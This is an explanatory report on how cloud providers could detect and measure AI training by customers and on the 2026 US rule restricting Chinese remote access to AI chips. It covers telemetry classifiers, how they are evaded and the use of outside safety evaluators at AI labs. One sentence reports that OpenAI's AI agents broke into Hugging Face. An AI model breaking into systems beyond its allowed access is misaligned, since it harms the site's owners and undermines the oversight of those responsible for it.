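The company that runs a data centre knows more about its customers' work than an inspector who counts the servers, because it keeps records to bill customers and to keep the machines and network working. Whatever the legal status of cloud computing, a rule on training by remote customers depends on these records, or on new ones that providers would have to keep.

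### What a provider records

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out what data they already collect.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Who the customer is |
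| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer can have done |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | What kind of work it was |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The kind of work and the amount |
| Code, training data, the model itself | Normally not | Which model the customer trained, and how |
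| What the model is for | Only if the customer tells it | Whether an end-use control applies |

Billing records are the most reliable records, since a customer can hardly alter the number of chips it rented. Customers can reduce what a provider learns from the other records, though doing so often slows training somewhat.

A customer's identity is harder to establish than the first row suggests, because a name and a bank account may belong to a front company. Banks investigate who ultimately owns their high-risk customers, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports. Heim and colleagues thought providers could do the same, since very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. A customer's purpose is even harder to establish, because no measurement of a chip can show whether a model will serve the military uses that BIS's May 2025 guidance covers.

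### How training differs from other work

Training a language model means repeating one step many thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts pieces of text. A backward pass then calculates how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the errors, and an update changes the parameters. Running a finished model to answer users' questions, called inference, needs only the forward pass.

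In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and exchange results before starting the next. A provider therefore sees many chips on a fast network, all busy for weeks, with regular traffic among themselves and little to or from the internet. Chips that serve users, by contrast, send answers out all day, and their load rises and falls with demand.

Training and inference also draw power differently. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a training cluster draws more power while it calculates and less while its chips exchange results, in a cycle that lasts about a second. Inference has no such cycle because users' requests arrive at irregular times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which the simultaneous peaks of training left about 3 per cent of the equipment's power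 rating unused, compared with 21 per cent for inference.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind that model, reports almost 20 seconds for each training step. Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so their detector might miss a run with steps this long unless it picked up shorter cycles within each step.

### Estimating the computation

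A provider can estimate the size of a run from four numbers:

computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × time

The provider knows from its bill how many chips the customer used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed. The provider has to assume what share of that speed the chips achieved, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of that assumption because DeepSeek published facts about the model that a provider would not normally know.

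DeepSeek used a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800. This chip has slower chip-to-chip links than the H100 but the same peak speed in the 16-bit format common in AI work, about 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the chips could have done at most 9.9×10^24 operations in that time (2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 989 trillion operations per second).

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24, operations, which is about a third of what the chips could have performed at their peak rate.

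DeepSeek's own figures for this share are higher, at 39 or 44 per cent, because they include attention, the part of the calculation that compares each token with others. The rule of six leaves it out. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a rate for each chip of 432 trillion operations a second with the whole attention calculation included and 385 trillion with half of it. The difference of 47 trillion is half the attention work, so subtracting the other half leaves 338 trillion, or 34 per cent of the peak.

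The reported chip-hours also match the reported training speed. At 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and about 2.67 million chip-hours. The remaining 120,000 or so chip-hours went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to its final tuning. All these figures come from DeepSeek, so they show that its account is internally consistent but not that it is true. A compute provider's bill would have been independent evidence.

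A provider that knew only the hours and assumed a share of 30 to 50 per cent would have estimated between 3×10^24 and 5×10^24 operations. That is accurate enough to show that V3 was far below 10^26, the level at which the Biden administration wanted developers to report their training runs. An estimate this rough could not show whether a run close to that level was above or below it.

Choosing the wrong peak can cause a larger error than guessing the share of it that the chips achieve. The specifications in the University of Tübingen's *H100* imply a peak of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. Its chips achieved only 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, so a provider that assumed the usual third would have estimated about twice the true amount of computation. Specification sheets often print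 figures twice as high as these, which apply only when the chip can skip some of the calculations. BIS's total processing performance multiplies speed by bit length, so a limit such as the 12 million in its November 2026 rule works out the same in either format.

Even specialists' estimates of the chips needed for a training run can differ. Heim and colleagues wrote that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak. If each chip's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, dividing the total by the operations one chip would perform in that time gives about 38,000.

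The estimate also covers everything the customer did with the chips. The same bill could pay for training one large model, training 20 small ones or running a popular chatbot, so the estimate is an upper limit on the size of any single training run. To narrow it down, the provider has to determine what kind of work the chips were doing.

### Proposals to use providers as checkers

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a more ambitious plan than reading bills. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough records of the training run to prove to inspectors how those weights were produced, and governments would track chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. In principle, an inspector could repeat a short stretch of the recorded training and check whether it led to the next snapshot.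 Shavit meant the scheme to keep models and data confidential, but it required changes to chips and solutions to several open technical problems.

That October, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme closer to existing practice. American providers would check the identity of customers above a threshold of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would change with the technology so that the scheme could leave smaller developers alone.

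Heim and colleagues extended this in 2024, proposing that providers help secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules. A customer renting enough chips to train a leading model would declare what it planned to run. To verify this, the provider's software would compare the declaration with the chips' activity, and staff would investigate if the two did not match. The proposal was modeled on banking, where a few firms check many customers on the government's behalf.

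Providers would have two advantages over the Pentagon's launch monitors. They can cut off a customer themselves, without calling Washington, and they have more time, since V3's main training run lasted almost eight weeks. But they would have to report the customers that pay them the most.

### Can software recognise training?

Heim and colleagues knew of a classifier that had told AI workloads apart with 95 per cent accuracy on a research data set, but they warned that a 5 per cent error rate might still be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. Four experiments in 2026 gave better results.

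Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, came closest to what a provider ordinarily sees. They used counters built into Nvidia's chips that measure power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cables to avoid trusting software on the machine. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but needed no examples of training. The method records the operator's declared work and raises an alarm when anything looks different. Kimpson and colleagues had earlier tried to identify training from a whole site's power draw.

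| Test | Signal | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Nine built-in counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Current, 10 million samples a second | 930 five-second recordings on one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier |
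| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Power of a whole site, at least two readings a second | Simulated data, in five-minute observations | At least 96% of training runs, at 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson, November | Current, about 200,000 samples a second | 23.4 hours on one H200 with a small model | At least 99.9% of training windows, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

None of the experiments used a real training run on thousands of chips. A run that size should have a stronger common rhythm than a single chip, and a provider would also know how many chips were involved, which is a strong clue. But a site's power meter also measures the power used by every other job in the building. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their method detects a regular cycle, so any other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

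Accuracy also fell when the experimenters disguised the training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier got only 43 to 87 per cent right on the hardest cases of a type it had not seen before. On Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, accuracy was 48 to 88 per cent until they added a further test, which raised it to at least 98 per cent. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the best disguise escaped detection in most five-minute observations but in only 13 per cent of day-long ones. In small-scale training, using this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. Longer observation therefore seems to favour the provider, which can observe for as long as the contract lasts.

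False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, software with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would flag 99 of the 100 but also about 300 others, so about three flags in four would be wrong. The provider can avoid most of the work of checking false alarms by looking only at jobs that use thousands of chips, which are few enough for someone to examine individually.

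Kimpson's method also depends on the quality of its recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor gave a false alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which would be easy to notice. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training without any sign that something was wrong. To catch such faults, Kimpson proposes occasionally running known training to check that the alarm goes off.

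Even with a perfect classifier, the provider would learn only that a customer was training a model. Most training is lawful, and whether a particular run needs a licence depends on who the customer is and sometimes on what the model is for. The classifier is therefore mainly useful for deciding which customers to ask for these details.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Providers could learn much more by reading customers' code and data, but under their terms of service they do so only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law compels them. A developer's methods may be worth far more than the computing time it rents, and some of the largest providers train competing models.

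The usual reply is that a provider can learn enough without looking at content. Rahman and Tajdari's counters, for example, give no access to a model's weights or training data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed the structure and weights of models. More detailed measurements may reveal more, which is an argument for slow meters, since a meter that takes two readings a second records far less than a probe that takes ten million.

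Heim and colleagues would also limit the checks to the few companies able to train leading models, and European privacy law protects companies much less strictly than individuals. In many cases providers would keep the records themselves and hand them over only when the law required it. These limits address privacy better than trade secrets, since a company may not want even its provider to analyse when it started a large run and how long it lasted. Foreign customers also worry that the records could reach the American government. Critics of Commerce's proposal to identify all foreign cloud customers said it would make American providers less competitive.

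With confidential computing, some chips, including the H100, can run a customer's work in an environment that the provider cannot read, and can produce a statement about that work that others can verify. A customer might prove that it had stayed below a limit on computation, or had not used a certain data set, without showing its code. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial service. The customer also decides what to reveal, so a government would have to require particular proofs before it could rely on them.

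### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An observer can see much more if the developer lets it in. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access to their offices and systems. The evaluators assess whether models are safe and do not check for transfers to foreign customers, so this was not export control. But the agreements show how much an AI company will reveal when it can negotiate the terms.

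On 15 October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, desks, company computers and tools much like those of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds customer data, exchanges with its lawyers and the architecture of its models. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong reason. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what they cover.

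A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them source code, training data, saved versions of models and talks with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI's limits on access are tighter than Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

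If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

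Apollo's publication terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, have different rules for conversations and documents. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

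Observers who have access may also be unable to keep up with the material. Earlier in the year, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had investigated how OpenAI's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents they used often lacked key details or was wrong. Commerce officials had faced a similar difficulty with the printouts from the Kama River truck factory.

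## November 2026: The US rule on remote access to AI chips

On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that requires companies selling AI chips to find out who will rent them. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect three days later, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

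The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* (Global News). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

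Nvidia's chief executive had resigned four days earlier over his affair with Megaspeed's former head. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who directed China affairs at the National Security Council under President Biden, thought this scandal had prompted the rule. The scandal may explain the timing, but the House had passed its first bill on remote access two years before.

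### When a supplier needs a licence

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined total processing performance of all the chips involved. These customers are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo, and their subsidiaries elsewhere. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Being aware of a high probability that the data centre gives or will give such access counts as knowing.

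BIS reviews applications case by case. Selling the same chips directly to a Chinese company is harder, because officials normally start from a presumption of refusal (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Officials may therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that it could not buy. This makes some sense, because a data centre can still cut off a customer's access.

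The threshold depends on how much computing power the data centre provides to these customers, whatever the size of the shipment. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt orders 50 servers from an American company and already rents 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a Chinese company. Those chips add up to 7.9 million TPP, so the American company needs no licence if the Chinese customer won't get any more computing power. But suppose the customer also rents 300 H100s at a site in Paris that pools its computing power with Frankfurt. The total is then 12.7 million TPP, and on the rule's wording the American company needs a licence to send even one server to Frankfurt, no matter who will use it.

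BIS counts sites such as Frankfurt and Paris together if they are "linked data centers", meaning they share resources and workloads as a single whole. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese and other covered customers from the rest.

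Lawyers disagree about whether to add unrelated customers' use together. WilmerHale counts all the access that covered companies receive, while Katten advises operators to keep a separate total for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese customers rent 400 H100s each, the data centre exceeds the threshold under WilmerHale's method but not under Katten's.

The rule also covers work done through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS includes customers from any country if they train models for a covered company, take part in the training or provide models to it. This makes it harder for a Chinese developer to hire a Singaporean firm to do its training. But read literally, the rule could also affect ordinary AI companies. A French developer that rents 1,000 H100s and supplies a model to a Chinese bank could bring the data centre it uses under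 the rule.

### Changes of use and existing customers

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive and acquire one a year later. BIS treats this change as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence if it takes the data centre over the threshold. The owner or operator must apply, even if it had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must therefore warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) cites this duty as one reason why keeping servers in a friendly country is no longer enough.

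Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these services would break without a licence. This is a gap in the rule, because nobody is exporting a chip or changing its use. BIS can still threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, and a data centre would struggle to stay competitive without them.

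The rule has one exception, for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The chips must do nothing else for the covered customer, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten found that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exception, because it lets operators serving recommender systems continue for only 90 days without a licence.

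The exception may also be hard to check. A recommender system is a trained model, and a provider that sees only power use and network traffic may not be able to tell whether a customer is training a recommender or a chatbot. The experiments on recognising workloads mostly tested whether training could be distinguished from other work, which is easier.

### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

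BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. It judges these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to forbidden buyers. Officials will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with BIS.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence, provided the supplier reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to a National Law Review (2026) summary, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

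BIS will therefore know how many chips an American cloud company has received in Malaysia, but the reports don't show who rents them or when. The separate limit on Chinese customers still applies, since BIS made no exception for American operators abroad.

Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among approved companies. Another part of the rule tightens controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips for outside designers. Without it, a Chinese company that could not rent or buy American chips might have its own designs made abroad.

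### Customer checks

BIS relies on suppliers to collect information from data centres, and on data centres to collect it from their customers. Officials do not routinely visit data centres under this rule.

The data centre must find out whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. The supplier must obtain those checks and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier can then resolve the doubt before shipping, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

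Under an ordinary end-use control, a supplier that knows little about its customer has little reason to apply for a licence, so it can benefit from not asking. This presumption removes that advantage, because a supplier that gets no answer is in much the same position as one that gets a bad answer.

But the presumption gives less protection against false answers. A data centre operator that wants both the chips and a large Chinese tenant has reason to accept the tenant's account of its own ownership. The supplier can then cite the paperwork as evidence that it did not know. The companies keep the records. BIS can examine them if it becomes suspicious, but it has had trouble completing even the small number of checks it selects for physical goods.

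It is also unclear how far the checks on ownership should go. The licence requirement covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a covered country, but the note on customer checks refers to "ownership or control" by people there. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats customers owned or controlled by Chinese individuals as covered. Holland & Knight says only that the note "appears" to broaden the meaning of ultimate parent. The difference matters for a company that a Chinese investor controls through a Singaporean firm. BIS said it asked about control to prevent companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

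Katten advises data centres to put the restrictions in their contracts. The operator would forbid resale to covered companies, ask customers what they intend to train, and reserve the right to audit or suspend them. Katten also advises lenders to examine a data centre's customers before financing it. If operators and lenders follow this advice, data centres may collect more information through their contracts than the rule requires.

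### What 12 million TPP can train

The National Law Review worked out how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

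The figure for the H100 is just over the threshold, since 757 H100s provide 11,984,824 TPP and 758 provide 12,000,656. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice the threshold, 26.9 million TPP, each year without a licence. But it would have limited new shipments, while the November rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. A company staying below the threshold with 757 H100s would have needed 3,683 hours, or about 153 days, at the same efficiency. The threshold would therefore have delayed V3 by a little over three months but not prevented it.

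At V3's efficiency, 757 chips would need more than 12 years to complete a larger run of 10^26 operations, the Biden administration's reporting level. The threshold hinders developers who rely on large amounts of computation much more than those who find ways to train with less. If BIS keeps the threshold at 12 million, renters will be able to train better models below it each year as methods improve.

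The rule also doesn't limit how long a company can rent the chips. A company could rent 757 H100s all year and get 6.6 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 more than twice. It could also rent 757 in each of several data centres, as long as the sites were not linked. Separate sites are poorly suited to training one large model, but they suit running a finished chatbot, because each site can run its own copy of the model for its own users.

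Still, the threshold is low compared with the amount of computing power Chinese companies may already have been renting. According to the reports IAPS cited, that amount was equivalent to 670,000 H100s. To continue at that level without licences, the companies would have to spread the chips over almost 900 unlinked data centres. The rule could greatly reduce large-scale renting if operators identify their customers correctly.

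### How it compares with launch monitoring

The comparison in this table is the author's own.

| | Satellite launches outside allied countries | Remote access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The company requests a monitor 21 business days before a meeting abroad | The supplier needs a licence before shipping if it knows that the data centre is or will be over the threshold. Otherwise it need not announce individual rentals |
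| Official present | A Pentagon monitor attends technical meetings and launch work unless DTSA waives attendance | None |
| Review of content | DTSA has up to ten business days to review a technical document | Nobody routinely reviews the code, training data or model |
| Who pays | The exporter reimburses the Pentagon | Suppliers and data centres pay for their own checks |
| Failure or change of plan | Investigating a failed launch needs a new licence, a control plan and monitors | A change of use that takes the data centre over the threshold needs a licence, and the operator must notice it |
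| Penalties | A monitor can suspend the launch campaign, and the State Department has obtained settlements of up to $32 million | BIS can cut off future chips or put a foreign company on the Entity List |

Launch monitors watch what engineers teach, whereas BIS is trying to limit the number of chips a foreign developer can use. BIS therefore mainly needs to know who the customer is and how much it rents. A data centre operator can determine the amount rented from its bills, without an expert present.

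How a customer uses the chips matters only in special cases. The recommender exception depends on the use, and a data centre whose customer is not Chinese must ask whether that customer is training a model for a Chinese company. Otherwise, a covered company that rents 800 H100s puts the data centre over the threshold, whether the company uses them to train a weapons model or to forecast the weather. BIS could consider the purpose when it decides on the licence, but the data centre does not have to judge whether a model is dangerous.

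The rule covers chips, servers and the controlled software and technology that go with them, but not general advice between engineers on training a model more efficiently. It would therefore not have required a licence for the help that Nvidia reportedly gave DeepSeek in 2024. Such advice could also help a customer make better use of the 757 H100s it can rent without a licence.

It also does not prevent the finished model from leaving the data centre. BIS removed the only American export control written for the weights of advanced models when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Once a Chinese company has downloaded the weights of a model it trained on rented chips, it can keep using the model even if the rental is ended.

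### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that the law lets BIS do everything in the rule. Congress gave BIS authority over exports, and BIS advised for years that providing computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it did not think it already had the necessary authority.

BIS can reply that it still regulates chips. Its licence requirement applies when someone ships or transfers them, and American law has long controlled goods according to their future use. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is persuasive for new chips being shipped to a data centre with a large Chinese customer. It is weaker for chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre for two years, when only the user changes. Treating a change of user as a transfer comes close to regulating the rental service itself,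 and the 90-day deadline comes closer still because it can apply even when the customer stays the same.

Congress could settle much of this question by passing the restrictions that Senate negotiators accepted on 3 December for the annual defence bill. Until it does, an operator that loses its supply of chips might have good grounds to challenge the rule.

### Were some rentals already unlawful?

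BIS also claims that part of its policy is old, and that the 2023 licence requirement for chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China has always applied when such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

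This older control has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rents 60 of the 100 chips in a small data centre, those chips total well below 12 million TPP but are more than half of the centre's chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same company could rent 757 without meeting either test.

The claim surprised many lawyers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "contestable". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, states that American controls did not bar such remote access before November. Representative Mike Lawler had told Congress the same when arguing for his bill.

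BIS has a reasonable case where someone built a data centre for a single Chinese customer, because that customer is not very different from a buyer. BIS's wording gives this some support, since it says "for" an entity rather than "to" one. But an operator in 2024 could not have learned from those words that it could rent 49 per cent of its capacity to a Chinese company but not 51. An operator that reports itself, as BIS advises, may earn some leniency, but it also concedes BIS's disputed reading, and Katten suggests speaking to a lawyer first.

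### Data centres in America and in allied countries

The most obvious gap in the rule is data centres in the United States. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Virginia without bringing the data centre under the rule, because the chip has not left the country. The National Law Review draws this conclusion from the text, which refers throughout to foreign data centres.

American officials can more easily demand records from a company in Virginia, or order it to stop, than they can with one in Johor. But they would first have to suspect something, because the customer checks that Commerce proposed for American cloud companies in 2024 apparently never took effect. A data centre in Germany may now have to give its chip supplier more detail about its customers than one in Virginia has to give anyone.

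For allies, the rule is also broader than launch monitoring. Congress exempted allied launches from compulsory monitors, but BIS included data centres everywhere outside the United States. Katten considers it good news that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips and serve ordinary customers without a licence. But they must collect information on ownership even if they have no Chinese customers, because their suppliers need evidence that they have none.

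An exemption for allies would have spared many companies this work, but Chinese customers could then have moved their rentals to the exempt countries, as they had earlier turned to Southeast Asia. BIS could reduce the burden by accepting a standard certificate from data centres that rent only small amounts of computing power to any one customer, since those customers could not reach the threshold even if they were Chinese.

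### Reactions in China, Malaysia and the industry

China objected the next day. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its law in other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* predicted that American companies would lose sales.

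The week before BIS acted, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures could help officials find missing chips, but would not identify the data centres' customers. The rule gives Malaysia a reason to go further, because BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions or stricter treatment of their chip purchases.

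John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman who had criticised Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, welcomed the rule. The industry's lawyers have focused on making it workable. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres, and WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. Some companies may prefer a clear numerical threshold to the May 2025 guidance, which depended on what a model would be used for.

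### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October, a month before the American rule, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign company could therefore send questions to a Chinese model over the internet without this counting as an export, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to install the same model on servers abroad.

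That distinction is close to BIS's old advice on cloud computing, in which the user gets the results while the technology stays with the provider. The distinction makes sense if China mainly wants to keep its methods and models from being copied, and it lets Chinese companies keep selling AI services abroad. The United States abandoned the same distinction for large chip rentals because it worries about what users can make with the chips.

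China's draft is closer to the Bucy report, since it covers know-how as well as finished products. It exempts technology that developers have already published in papers or open-source releases, and this exemption would cover much of what DeepSeek has disclosed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The Chinese government would learn of a transfer before it happened, as the Pentagon learns of a technical meeting about a launch before it takes place.
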